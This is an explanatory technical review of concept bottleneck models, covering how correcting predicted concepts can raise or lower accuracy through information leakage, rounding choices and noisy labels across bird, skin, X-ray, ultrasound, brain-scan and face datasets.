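A user can't report the colour of a wing that is out of sight, but the model still needs a number for it. A common practice is to enter 0, which also means "absent". Shin and colleagues tested this on photographs for which the encoder had predicted every concept correctly, so corrections should have changed nothing. Instead, the error kept rising as they corrected more concepts, to more than seven times its starting level.

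"Correctly" here means in agreement with the species label. Black terns are labeled as having black wings, so the correct value is 1 even when the wings are hidden. Entering 0 instead adds one to the black tern's mismatch count and subtracts one from the count of every species without black wings. If another species differs from the black tern in three concepts, two such zeros can be enough to make that species the closer match.

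Setting a whole group to zero can also make a bird resemble a different species. If 40% of a species' photographs have the label "brown wing", 35% "grey wing" and 25% "buff wing", no colour has a majority, so the species gets a zero for all three. The label predictor may learn that a bird with no recorded wing colour belongs to that species.

These zeros contradict the values recorded for the species, so strictly speaking they aren't corrections. The damage comes from entering "unknown" as "absent", which Shin and colleagues advise against for hidden parts. The simplest alternative is to keep the encoder's prediction.

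It isn't entirely clear how Koh and colleagues handled hidden concepts in 2020. In the main text of their paper, they say they replaced a concept only if it was visible in the photograph, to keep the experiment realistic. Hidden concepts would then have kept their predicted values, and this kind of harm couldn't have occurred. But in the appendix, they say they set the corrected values of hidden concepts to 0, whatever the species label was, a practice that Shin and colleagues later found harmful.

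The appendix is more specific, so it probably describes the experiment more accurately. If so, the paper's bird curves understate what correction can do, and the zeros may have contributed to the slow early gains. The zeros are unlikely to explain why the joint model with raw scores gained nothing, because the joint model with probabilities did gain, presumably with hidden parts treated the same way.

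## Rounded and unrounded concept values

Galliamov and colleagues found that their bird models lost accuracy partway through correction, and they attributed the drop to leakage. Passing only 0s and 1s to the label predictor, instead of soft values, usually makes corrections less likely to lower accuracy, but it may also make the model less accurate before any corrections.

### How a true correction can halve accuracy

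A hypothetical model separates two equally common bird species using one concept, "black wings", which both species have. The encoder outputs 0.7 for every bird of species A and 0.95 for every bird of species B, perhaps because B's feathers are glossier. The label predictor predicts A when the value is below 0.8 and B when it is above, so it classifies every bird correctly.

A user then corrects the wing value to 1 in every photograph. The corrections are right, but every wing value is now above 0.8, so the model always predicts "B" and its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%.

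A hard model rounds both 0.7 and 0.95 to 1, so it can't do better than 50% on these birds. Corrections don't lower its accuracy, but only because its label predictor never received the extra information.

The concept set in this example is incomplete, since black wings can't separate the two species. Leakage can cause the same loss of accuracy even when the set is complete. Suppose that B also has a red crown, which A lacks, and that the encoder always detects it. If the label predictor has learned to use only the wing score, correcting the wings still lowers accuracy to 50%, even though the crown alone identifies the species.

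### The 2021 demonstrations

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained knee X-ray models that each had only one of the ten concepts, and compared them with a predictor that received the concept's true value. The table gives the error (RMSE) in grades.

| Input to the label predictor | One concept (range over the ten) | All ten concepts |
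|---|---|---|
| Joint encoder's prediction | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential encoder's prediction | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent encoder's prediction | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| True value | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

For every concept, the joint model had a lower error than a predictor given the concept's true value. In the most extreme case, the errors were 0.44 and 0.80. Margeloiu and colleagues didn't correct these one-concept models, but correcting the concept would leave the label predictor with only its true value, so the error in that case would probably rise to at least about 0.80. They used λ = 1, as Koh and colleagues did for their main knee model, so leakage doesn't require a very low λ.

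Correcting the main model still helped because the ten true values together predict severity very well (last column). A full correction therefore adds much more information than it erases.

The sequential models had a lower error than the true values for nine of the ten concepts and the same error for the other, though Margeloiu and colleagues judged the two to be about equally accurate and recommended independent training. The sequential models' encoders never saw the severity grade in training, which suggests that leakage doesn't require joint training either.

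In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this more directly. Their task was to tell odd from even handwritten digits, using the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed all 4s and 5s from the data, so both concepts were false for every image and their true values could not help with the task. A sequential model reached 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, since half of the digits were odd.

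This happens because a concept's probability depends on how far an image lies from the encoder's decision boundary. A 9 may look more like a 4 than a 0 does, and so get a higher probability of being a 4. The two probabilities therefore contain information about the digit's shape, which the label predictor can use. If an oracle corrected both concepts, every image would get the same two zeros and accuracy would return to 50%.

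In another test, Mahinpei and colleagues created three independent yes-or-no concepts and a label that was positive when at least two of them were true. They gave a joint model only two of the concepts and measured its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The true values of those two concepts allow an AUC of 0.875, but the joint model reached 0.999 because its values for them also carried information about the third.

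Adding an extra unlabelled value (a small residual channel) to the model didn't solve the problem. The value didn't reliably represent the missing concept, and it sometimes carried information about the two named concepts.

### Hard concepts, predicted one after another

In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) tested whether hard concepts would make corrections work. They trained the label predictor on true concepts, as in independent training. To make a prediction, their model draws 200 random sets of 0s and 1s according to the encoder's probabilities, rather than rounding them at 0.5. A concept with probability 0.7 is present in about 70% of the sets. The model then runs the label predictor on each set and averages the outputs.

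Drawing each concept separately can produce impossible combinations. Suppose an animal must have either fur or scales, and the encoder gives each a probability of 0.5. Half of the draws will then have both or neither. The paper therefore also presents an *autoregressive* model, which predicts the concepts in a fixed order, each based on the ones already drawn. Once it has drawn "fur", it can give "scales" a probability near zero.

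A correction in this model can also change concepts that come earlier in the order. Suppose fur comes first and the user enters "scales". The model still draws "fur" half the time, but it weights each draw by the probability it would have assigned to "scales" after that draw. Draws with fur get a weight near zero, so the probability of fur falls to almost nothing.

Havasi and colleagues used the CUB bird photographs and hospital records from 17,289 patients. The hospital task was to predict an early warning score from 0 to 15, which rises as a patient's vital signs become more abnormal. The 22 hospital concepts, such as "severe fever", came from the scoring rules, so the set was complete. The "all concepts right" column gives the share of bird photographs with no mistake in any of the 112 concepts.

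| Model | Birds: all concepts right | Birds: species right | Hospital: score right | Effect of corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 48.1% | 72.8% | 45.9% | better |
| Soft, sequential | 46.1% | 73.9% | 47.6% | worse |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% | 48.0% | worse |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% | 47.9% | worse |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% | 46.6% | better |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.4% | 81.7% | 48.5% | best |

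The joint model with λ = 0.01 identified 82.1% of the birds but got all the concepts right for only one photograph in a thousand, so it must have been using the concept values as a code for the species. Corrections disrupt such a code, and the sequential and joint models still made mistakes after the oracle had supplied every concept.

Corrections helped sequential bird models in the experiments of Koh, Singhi and Shin, so soft values don't always cause harm. It isn't clear why Havasi and colleagues saw harm.

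Havasi and colleagues also trained hard models with only some of the concepts and added a side channel (their name for a residual channel) of 20 unnamed yes-or-no values for the hospital data and 100 for the birds. With the channel, the hard models were as accurate as soft joint models. Corrections on the hospital data worked as well as in a model trained on all the concepts. On the birds, they worked nearly as well unless the model had only one or two groups of named concepts. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) nevertheless cites this work for the claim that a side channel makes a model harder to correct.

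The autoregressive model takes longer to train than the soft models. On the bird data, each pass through the training data took 83 seconds instead of 53, and the model needed 200 passes instead of 60, so training took about 4.6 hours instead of 53 minutes.

### Soft, hard and sampled values compared

In 2023, Shin and colleagues kept the encoder and label predictor the same and passed the predicted concepts between them as soft, hard or *sampled* values. Sampled values are random 0s and 1s, as in the work of Havasi and colleagues, but Shin and colleagues used 5 draws instead of 200.

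Hard and sampled values started with a higher error than soft ones, but the gap narrowed with more corrections. It must close once every concept is corrected, because the label predictor then receives the same 0s and 1s in all three cases. The gap closed much faster when Shin and colleagues corrected the most uncertain concepts first than when they chose concepts at random, probably because this removes the largest rounding errors first. Rounding 0.55 to 1, for example, changes the value much more than rounding 0.98 to 1.

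Sampling doesn't prevent leakage if the label predictor is trained on the encoder's draws instead of true concepts. In the two-species example, suppose the label predictor gives B a probability of 60% when it receives a 1 and 10% when it receives a 0. For species A, B's average probability over many draws is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45%, so the model predicts A. For species B, the average is 0.95 × 60% + 0.05 × 10% = 57.5%, so the model predicts B. Correcting the concept to 1 makes B's probability 60% for both species, and accuracy again falls to 50%. Havasi and colleagues avoided this problem by training the label predictor on true concepts. In this example, a predictor trained that way could learn only that black wings don't separate the two species.

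Rounded values can also leak information. A single 0 or 1 carries little, but ten of them can form 1,024 different patterns, and the encoder's mistakes may correlate with the label. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless rounded concepts captured more about the images than one might expect.

### Measuring leakage

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as the information that the predicted concepts ĉ give about the label y when the true concepts c are already known:

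I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

H is the uncertainty that remains about the label. The two terms are estimated by the log losses of two classifiers, one trained on the true concepts alone and the other on the true and predicted concepts together. The estimated leakage is the first loss minus the second. In the two-species example, the true concept leaves a 50–50 choice, an uncertainty of 0.69 nats. The soft value removes all of it, so the leakage is 0.69 nats.

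They tested the measure on artificial data with 30 known levels of leakage. The estimates generally fell as the true leakage fell, but their quality depended on the classifier. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, was the most reliable. Random forests often gave negative values, though the true quantity cannot be negative. In a preliminary test on soft joint models, leakage decreased as λ increased. This fits the 2020 knee results, where true corrections harmed only the model with a very low λ.

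Makonnen and colleagues didn't measure the gain from correction, but the definition implies a relationship. Suppose that the label predictor makes the best possible use of whatever values it receives, before and after correction. The fall in log loss from correcting every concept is then

H(y | ĉ) − H(y | c) = I(y; c | ĉ) − I(y; ĉ | c)

The first term on the right measures what the true values add to the predicted ones, and the second measures the leakage that correction removes. A model that leaks a lot can therefore still gain from correction if its concept predictions were poor enough. In the two-species example, the true value adds nothing, so the log loss rises by 0.69 even with an ideal label predictor.

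Real label predictors aren't ideal, and a correction can give them values they never learned to use. In the bird data, the 112 true concepts identify the species completely, so H(y | c) is zero and the leakage of the whole set is also zero for any encoder. Yet Havasi and colleagues saw their soft models get worse on this data when corrected. By this measure, no information about the species was lost, so the harm must come from the label predictor, which had learned to use distorted concept values and couldn't make good use of true ones.

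A low score for the whole concept set therefore doesn't guarantee that corrections are safe. Measuring one concept at a time is more informative, because a single wing score can contain more information about the species than the true wing colour does, even if it adds none once all the true concepts are known.

### What the price is, and when to pay it

The most recent figures suggest that, before correction, hard models are only slightly less accurate than soft ones. Park compared soft models with hard ones that, like those of Havasi and colleagues, average over possible sets of 0s and 1s. The hard models were 0.3 percentage points less accurate on the birds, which is within the variation between training runs. They were 0.8 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 1.3 points less on CIFAR-100, a similar set of small everyday images with 100 classes.

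In 2022, Havasi and colleagues found a larger gap on the birds, with 3.2 points between the plain hard model and the best soft joint one. The autoregressive model reduced it to 1 point. The bird comparison somewhat favors the hard models, though, because they trained for longer and had a two-layer label predictor instead of a linear one. On the hospital data, where all the models made the same number of training passes, the best soft model was 1.4 points ahead of the plain hard model and 0.5 points behind the autoregressive one.

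The choice between hard and soft values depends on how often users make corrections. Suppose a hard model is 1 point less accurate than a soft one on images that nobody corrects but 10 points more accurate on corrected ones. The hard model then has higher overall accuracy if users correct more than one image in eleven. Soft values are usually the better choice for a model that runs without supervision, and Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is useful.

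Independent training with soft values is an easier option. Corrections improved such models in both Koh's and Havasi's experiments, and the label predictor can't learn to use leaked information. But before correction, its inputs are fractions, which were absent from its training data. This may be why the soft independent model was slightly less accurate than the plain hard one on the hospital data (45.9% against 46.6%), although their concept predictions were equally accurate.

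### The uncertainty that rounding discards

A soft value can cause leakage, but it can also reflect the encoder's uncertainty about a concept, which can help the label predictor. Suppose that species A has black wings and a red crown, species B has neither, and the label predictor predicts A if the two values add up to more than 1 and B if they add up to less. A bird of species B is partly in shadow, and the encoder outputs 0.55 for black wings and 0.02 for a red crown. The sum is 0.57, so the soft model correctly predicts B. Rounding treats the near guess about the wings as equal to the strong evidence about the crown. The values become 1 and 0, which add up to exactly 1, so the prediction is a tie.

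In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models*, Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022) give a case in which a model can detect one class only by using its uncertainty about a concept. Rounding the concept's value would make that class impossible to recognise.

This is a strong objection to rounding at 0.5 but a weaker one to sampling. In the shadow example, about 54% of the draws have black wings but no red crown, which is a tie, 44% have neither feature, which favours B, and about 1% have both, which favours A. The average therefore correctly favours B, even though the label predictor receives only 0s and 1s. With as few as 5 draws, the average can be noisy, which may partly explain why sampled values started with a higher error in the comparison by Shin and colleagues.

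Lockhart and colleagues instead keep soft values and try to remove the leaked information from them. They use Monte Carlo dropout, which repeats a prediction many times with random parts of the network switched off. If the encoder's prediction for the wings varies between runs, that prediction is uncertain. Lockhart and colleagues report that this method produces soft concept values without leaked information.

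A hard model can still show the user how uncertain each concept is by displaying the encoder's unrounded value. If the value for black wings is 0.55, she can see that this is the concept to check first.

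## Skin lesions and birds labelled photo by photo

Full correction works so well on CUB because majority voting gives every photograph of a species the same concepts. In 2023, Shin and colleagues also tested corrections on two datasets in which each photograph keeps its own concept labels, one of skin conditions and the other CUB without the vote. In both, replacing predicted concepts with their true values could raise the error.

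### Skin lesions

SkinCon is a collection of skin photographs on which dermatologists marked 48 visible features. The paper that introduced it, *SkinCon* (2023), gives the examples of ulcers and friability, meaning tissue that looks as if it would bleed easily. Both can be signs of cancer. According to *DermKG* (2026), the collection has 3,230 usable photographs, not counting 460 that the dermatologists judged unsuitable. The average photograph shows only about three of the 48 features.

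For concepts, Shin and colleagues used the 22 features that appear in at least 50 photographs, and they trained models to predict whether the condition was benign or malignant. Only 13% of the photographs are in the malignant class, so a model that always predicted "benign" would have an error of just 13%. They therefore averaged the error rates of the two classes, which gives such a model an error of 50%.

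Corrections helped the independent model, but its average error was still about 29% when all 22 concepts were correct. On CUB, full correction reduced the error to 0%.

Corrections made the sequential and joint models worse, whichever rule Shin and colleagues used to choose the next concept. For the joint models, they tried λ = 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 5, and corrections didn't lower the error at any of these values. On the knee X-rays, by contrast, corrections harmed a model with λ = 0.01 but helped one with λ = 1.

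The test set had only about 485 photographs, with about 63 malignant cases. One more missed cancer would raise the average error by 0.8 percentage points, so the 29% is a rough figure. The direction of the effect is more reliable, because it was the same for the sequential model and both kinds of joint model.

### The same birds without the vote

Shin and colleagues trained models on the crowdworkers' original answers for each CUB photograph. They gave the label predictor a second layer so it could learn more complex rules. Correcting concepts in random order didn't lower the error, and neither did starting with the most uncertain ones. Starting with the worst predictions lowered the error for about the first ten corrections, after which it began to rise. No user could follow this order, because it requires knowing the true values in advance.

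Saralajew and colleagues didn't test corrections, but their measurements suggest a reason. They trained a joint CBM on each kind of label. The last row of the table shows how well the true concepts alone identify the species.

| | Species labels | Photo labels |
|---|---|---|
| CBM: concepts right | 94.8% | 80.2% |
| CBM: species right | 72.6% | 58.2% |
| True concepts only: species right | 100% | 37.5% |

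With species labels, the true concepts identify the bird better than the model does, so correcting every concept can raise accuracy a lot. With photo labels, the model does better than the recorded concepts, and replacing every prediction with the recorded answer should lower accuracy by about 20 points, even if the label predictor makes good use of those answers. Rounding the predictions makes little difference, since a linear classifier given only the rounded values still identified 52% of the birds.

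Predictions can be more useful than the recorded answers because the encoder uses the whole photograph and what it learned from other birds. Suppose a crowdworker recorded a crow's wings as grey because of the light. The encoder predicts black, as for most crows, and the label predictor correctly classifies the bird as a crow. Correcting the prediction to grey matches the record but makes the bird look like another species.

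This may also be why the error began to rise after only ten corrections. An encoder that gets 80% of the 112 concepts right makes about 22 mistakes per photograph. If Shin's encoder was about that accurate, the error began to rise while some of its predictions still disagreed with the record.

*An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) tested the effect of annotation noise more directly, on CUB and a set of animal photographs. As the noise increased, corrections helped less and accuracy after full correction fell. This was true for all six ways of choosing which concepts to correct.

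### Atypical birds

Majority voting makes corrections effective again, but it disadvantages atypical birds. For example, the model tends to classify white-bellied black terns correctly only when their underparts are set to "black", which is false for the bird in the photograph. Shin and colleagues point out that interventions can make this bias worse, because they help these birds only by entering the false value.

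The standard intervention curve hides the problem because it treats the species' majority value as correct for every bird. A curve for only the atypical birds, using the values visible in each photograph, would be more informative.

Shin and colleagues illustrate why this matters with a hypothetical model that predicts people's occupations from photographs and uses race as one of its concepts. If most physicians in the data are white, majority voting labels all of them as white. The model would then correctly identify an Asian person as a physician only if it predicted that they were white. Shin and colleagues concede that the example may be exaggerated, and they leave the trade-off between accuracy and fairness to later work.

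Species labels give better intervention curves, but they also weaken the link between a concept and the part of the bird it describes. Saralajew and colleagues built a model that computes each concept from a small patch of the photograph, so they could check which patch it used. The patch for a body concept was close to the right part of the body in only 18% of the cases tested with species labels, compared with 46% with photo labels. With species labels, the model computed most body, wing and tail concepts from the head, which is very distinctive.

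### Artificial data with one property changed at a time

To find out why corrections work so much better on some datasets than on others, Shin and colleagues generated their own. The standard version has 100 concepts and 100 classes, with 100 examples of each class. The classes come in pairs that differ in only two concepts. Each input is

x = W·c + z

where c is the list of concept values, W is a fixed matrix of random weights and z is random noise. Shin and colleagues varied one property at a time and corrected the most uncertain concepts first.

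The first property was the noise level. At a moderate level (0.5), two corrections halved the error. At an extreme level (2.0), halving the error took 17 corrections, because the encoder predicted the concepts much less accurately. Uncertainty was also less useful for finding the encoder's mistakes. At a very low level (0.1), the error was near zero without corrections.

Next, they hid some of the concepts from the model. With half the concepts hidden, correcting all the others still left about 13% error, compared with zero when none were hidden. Almost all of this error follows from how the data was built. A pair of classes becomes indistinguishable if both of the concepts that separate them are hidden, which happens for (50/100) × (49/99) = 25% of pairs. The model can then only guess between the two and is wrong half the time, so the expected error is about 12%.

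Finally, they made the concepts vary within each class by flipping each value with probability d. This raised the error both before and after correction. Here too, some error is unavoidable. If both of the concepts that separate a pair are flipped, the example looks like the other class, and if one is flipped, it's a tie. Even with every concept known, the error within a pair is therefore

d² + ½ × 2d(1 − d) = d

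If one value in ten is flipped, about 10% of the examples will be misclassified. Majority voting removes this variation from the bird labels.

Shin and colleagues don't report that corrections raised the error in any of these three tests. They only became less effective.

### What could explain the harm on SkinCon

In the artificial data, hidden concepts and variation within a class limit what full correction can achieve. Either could explain why the independent model's error stopped falling at 29% on SkinCon, but Shin and colleagues didn't measure how much each contributes. Another possible reason is that the label predictor was a single linear layer trained on only about 350 malignant cases.

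Shin and colleagues suspect that corrections made the other models worse because of a combination of too few concepts and leakage, which a correction erases. This is plausible for the joint models, which they say had a low error to begin with. A label predictor trained on the true concepts still had an error of about 29%, so a joint model that starts below that will almost certainly get worse when its label predictor has only the true concepts to work with.

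The harm to the sequential model is harder to explain, because its encoder isn't trained on the label. The independent model has the same encoder and gained from corrections, so the harm must come from what the sequential model's label predictor learned. One possible reason is that the encoder started out as DeepDerm, a network trained to tell benign from malignant lesions. Its concept scores may still contain some of that information, and a label predictor trained on those scores could learn to use it. Shin and colleagues don't make this argument or measure leakage on SkinCon. Repeating the experiment with an encoder that has no previous training on skin cancer would test this explanation.

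Later work on skin images doesn't settle the question. *A Two-Step Concept-Based Approach for Enhanced Interpretability and Trust* (2024) reports that correcting concepts helps with the diagnosis of skin lesions. Its label predictor is a large language model, though, which presumably hadn't been fitted to the encoder's scores as a sequential label predictor is. In *Open-Linguistic Concept Unified Learning for Cross-Site Interpretable Dermatology Image Diagnosis* (2026), Wu, Tan and colleagues trained a model on SkinCon and other skin datasets, and they present doctors' corrections as one of its main uses. But the model also weights each concept by its estimated reliability, so its results are weak evidence about ordinary CBMs.

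### Chest X-rays

Laguna and colleagues' (2024) experiments on chest X-rays support the idea that an encoder's earlier training matters. They used about 54,000 X-rays from the MIMIC-CXR dataset and 49,000 from CheXpert. The label was whether the X-ray showed any finding, and the 13 concepts included pneumonia, fractures and fluid around the lungs. Software had extracted the labels and concepts from radiologists' reports.

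One of their models was a *post hoc CBM*, which adds a concept layer to a network already trained on the label, then trains a new label predictor on the predicted concepts. On MIMIC-CXR, corrections helped this model slightly, did nothing or made it worse. On CheXpert, they did nothing or made it worse.

Laguna and colleagues don't report such harm for the ordinary joint CBM, and on MIMIC-CXR they found that independent, sequential and joint training gave similar results. Sequential training alone therefore doesn't seem to be enough to cause harm. However, the post hoc CBM and the sequential SkinCon model both used encoders that were derived from a network trained on the label. Before correction, the post hoc CBM also had a higher AUC than the joint one on MIMIC-CXR (0.801 against 0.765), as we would expect if its concept scores carried extra information about the label.

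They also tested artificial data, where corrections worked well on the post hoc CBM if the 30 available concepts fully determined the label, but made it worse if the label also depended on 90 hidden concepts. In Shin's tests, hidden concepts only limited the gain. Harm may therefore require both missing concepts and a label predictor that has learned to find the missing information in the concept scores.

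Missing concepts are a less convincing explanation for the chest X-rays. Twelve of the 13 concepts are findings, so their true values should nearly determine whether there is any finding. The label predictor may instead have been poorly suited to true values.

Chauhan and colleagues, who reported gains on CheXpert in 2022, entered 0 for any finding labelled uncertain, so some of the "true" values in their experiment were guesses. Laguna and colleagues left those X-rays out.

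### Breast ultrasound: how far to move a wrong value

In *Learning a Clinically-Relevant Concept Bottleneck for Lesion Detection in Breast Ultrasound*, Bunnell, Glaser and colleagues (2024) found that the size of a correction can determine whether it helps. They used 8,854 images from 994 women. Their model finds a lesion, predicts five standard features, such as an irregular shape or a blurred margin, and then predicts whether the lesion is cancer. They trained the label predictor on the encoder's soft predictions.

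They changed only the concepts whose probability was on the wrong side of 0.5. A *minimal* correction moved the probability just past 0.5, to 0.51 if the feature was present. A *maximal* correction moved it to 0.99 in that case. The table gives the AUC for cancer.

| Label predictor | No correction | Minimal | Maximal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.863 | 0.885 | 0.839 |
| Non-linear | 0.865 | 0.875 | 0.823 |
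| Non-linear, with residual channel | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.851 |

Maximal correction lowered the AUC in all three models, although the differences are small compared with the uncertainty in each figure (about ±0.03). Bunnell and colleagues think the AUC fell because values as extreme as 0.99 were unlike those in the label predictor's training data.

Changing only the wrong concepts may have added to the problem. If two lesions both have a blurred margin and the encoder scores them 0.7 and 0.3 for it, a maximal correction leaves the first score at 0.7 and raises the second to 0.99. The lesion whose margin the encoder missed then looks more suspicious than the one it got right, which can lower AUC because AUC depends on how the model ranks lesions. A minimal correction raises the second score only to 0.51.

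The recorded values were also one radiologist's judgement. A second radiologist agreed with her fairly well on margins (a kappa of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance) but much less on the appearance of the tissue behind the lesion (0.31). Using a value of 0.99 for both means treating both judgements as nearly certain.

### Brain scans: corrections that don't fit together

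*TRACE* (Tarek, Saber and colleagues, 2026) studied 361 pairs of brain scans from 91 patients with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. Its model predicts whether the tumour has disappeared, shrunk, stayed stable or grown between two scans. The encoder estimates the tumour's size on each scan, and fixed formulas calculate the percentage change and whether it passes clinical thresholds.

The model's macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives all four outcomes equal weight, was 0.477 without corrections. When the most helpful concepts were corrected first, the score averaged 0.576 over the first eight corrections. This is probably optimistic, because the concepts appear to have been ranked on the same data used to measure the gain. In random order, the average was 0.392, and the score fell below its starting point after more than two corrections, even though training had included true concept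 values.

Incomplete concepts may also contribute here, since applying the clinical thresholds directly to the true measurements gave a score of only 0.346. But Tarek and colleagues attribute the drop under random correction to measurements that are no longer consistent with each other. Suppose a tumour grows from 10 to 11 cm³, but the encoder estimates 20 and 22. Both pairs give growth of 10%, which counts as stable. If a doctor corrects only the first estimate, the tumour seems to have grown from 10 to 22 cm³, or by 120%, far above the 40% threshold for progression.

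## Faces and simulated robots: models that represent each concept by a vector

One suspected cause of harm in the skin-lesion models was that a correction erases leaked information. A *concept embedding model* (CEM) keeps this information after a correction because it represents each concept by a vector (a list of numbers) that it computes from the image. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) introduced the design and tested it on photographs of birds and faces.

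### Two vectors for each concept

For every concept, a CEM computes two vectors from the image, c⁺ for "present" and c⁻ for "absent". A scoring layer turns the pair into p, the probability that the concept is present. The label predictor then receives a mixture of the two:

ĉ = p·c⁺ + (1 − p)·c⁻

In the image experiments, each vector had 16 numbers. The label predictor was a single linear layer that received the mixtures for all the concepts, and it was trained jointly with the rest of the model.

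A correction sets p to 1 or 0, so the label predictor receives only c⁺ or only c⁻. In an invented example with two numbers per vector, the concept is "smiling". For one photograph, the "present" vector c⁺ is (2, 0.5) and the "absent" vector c⁻ is (−1, 0.5). The model gives smiling a probability p of 0.1, so the mixture is (−0.7, 0.5). When a user enters "smiling", p becomes 1 and the mixture becomes (2, 0.5).

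The second number stays the same. It might reflect the person's age, which isn't one of the concepts. For an older person who is smiling, the corrected vector might be (2, −0.5), and the label predictor could still tell the two people apart. In a plain CBM, the label predictor would receive a 1 for both. The second number is a form of leakage that survives the correction. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) found in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* that this becomes a weakness on noisy images, where the leaked information can be misleading.

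### Random corrections during training

A CEM doesn't automatically respond well to corrections. If the model gives a concept that is present a probability of 0.1, the "absent" vector makes up 90% of the mixture, and training still pushes that vector towards producing the right label. The label predictor therefore gets little training on the "present" vector, which a correction would select.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues therefore added *RandInt*, which makes random corrections during training. Each time the model processes a training image, each concept's probability has a 25% chance of being replaced by the concept's true value. If a corrected concept is present, the label predictor receives only its "present" vector, so the label loss changes that vector but not the "absent" one. At test time, the model uses its own probabilities until a user corrects them.

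CEMs trained with RandInt responded much better to corrections than CEMs trained without it. On the bird data, a higher chance of random correction during training slightly lowered accuracy before any test-time correction, and the benefit levelled off at a chance of around 25%. RandInt didn't have the same effect on plain or hybrid models.

Even with RandInt, a model rarely trains on a fully corrected example. With six concepts, RandInt corrects an average of 1.5 per example, and it corrects all six in only one of every 4,096 examples on average. MixCEM, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues proposed in 2025, adds a training term for the fully corrected case.

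### Faces: six concepts and 256 classes

CelebA contains about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, each labelled for 40 yes-or-no attributes. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues took the eight attributes closest to an even split between "yes" and "no". Each combination of the eight answers is one class, which gives 2⁸ = 256 possible classes. The model had to predict the class but received only six of the eight attributes as concepts, so the concept set was incomplete.

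They used about 16,900 photographs, one in every twelve, and shrank each to 64 × 64 pixels. According to the 2025 paper, only 230 of the classes occur in the training photographs, some far more often than others.

These classes have no practical use, but they make it easy to see what corrections can achieve. A prediction is right only if all eight attributes are right. If a model got each attribute right 88% of the time, with independent mistakes, it would predict the class correctly for 0.88⁸ = 36% of the photographs. Correcting the six concepts would leave two attributes to get right, and accuracy would rise to 0.88² = 77%.

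A plain CBM can't do this, because after full correction it has no information about the two missing attributes. The six true values leave four possible classes, so if the missing attributes were independent coin flips, the model would be right 25% of the time. The real figure should be higher, because some combinations of attributes are more common than others.

The table gives 2025 results for accuracy before correction and 2022 results for the effect of correcting concepts in random order. The two columns come from separately trained models.

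| Model | Accuracy before correction (2025) | Effect of corrections (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 25.4% | has no concepts to correct |
| Plain CBM, soft | 24.2% | overtakes the hybrid after several |
| Hybrid CBM | 35.4% | almost none |
| CEM with RandInt | 34.9% | overtakes the plain CBM |

Before correction, the hybrid and the CEM were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than the plain CBM. Of the two, only the CEM also improved strongly when its concepts were corrected. In 2025, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues again found that plain CBMs did much worse after correction than models that keep their extra information when concepts are corrected, both on this task and on others with missing concepts.

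The CEM also beat the standard network by 9.5 percentage points before any correction. This is probably because each class has only about 50 training photographs, while every photograph helps the model learn all six concepts.

### Why hybrid models barely respond

A Hybrid CBM also passes on information about the missing attributes through its residual channel. But as Koh and colleagues warned, the channel can carry a second copy of the named concepts, and correcting a concept doesn't change that copy.

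Suppose a hybrid model scores a class of smiling people as

s = 1 × smiling + 4 × u

where u is an unlabelled value that also reflects whether the person is smiling. The model predicts the class if s is above 2.5. The encoder misses a smile and outputs 0.1 for both values, so s is 0.5. Correcting "smiling" to 1 raises s only to 1.4, and the prediction stays wrong. In a CEM, the correction would replace all the numbers that belong to "smiling".

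Training doesn't prevent this, because the label loss is the same whichever route the information takes. In 2022, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues gave the hybrid as many values as the CEM. The hybrid had 6 named concepts and 90 unlabelled values on the faces, and 112 named concepts and 1,680 unlabelled values on the birds. Passing the concepts on as raw scores instead of probabilities didn't make the hybrid more responsive.

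Corrections did work in most of Havasi's hard models with a side channel. Those channels were much narrower, and the label predictor had learned from true concepts. Either difference could explain why corrections worked better there.

### When the user enters wrong values

Experts make mistakes, so Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also entered wrong values on purpose. These barely affected the hybrid model either. The plain models lost accuracy quickly, while the CEM's accuracy fell only after a few wrong values. The researchers suggest that the wrong vector still contains useful information about the label. In the "smiling" example, choosing the wrong vector changes the first number but not the second.

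Huang, Lai and Yue (*Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, 2025, revised 2026) found that models which gain more accuracy from correct concept values also tend to lose more from wrong ones. They compared a plain CBM, a CEM and their own LDCBM, which is a plain CBM with an extra training term that sorts the network's image features into separate groups. On the bird data, LDCBM gained more than the CEM when all the values were correct and lost more when all were wrong. Results on CelebA and a set of animal photographs were similar.

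One would expect this if the models differ mainly in how much they rely on the named concepts. With a linear label predictor, changing a concept's value changes the score by the concept's weight times the size of the change. A larger weight therefore increases both the benefit of a correct value and the harm of a wrong one.

Huang and colleagues also link the response to how well a model's features are organised, which they score from 0 to 1. Their CelebA results fit this link poorly. The plain CBM had the lowest score (0.34, against 0.37 for the CEM and 0.40 for LDCBM), yet LDCBM's gain from right values only approached the plain CBM's. They trained each model once and describe the link as an association.

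Their results also differ from the 2022 results, in which the CEM responded better to correction than the plain CBM on the faces. The two CelebA tasks weren't the same, since the CEM's accuracy before correction was 53% in one and 35% in the other.

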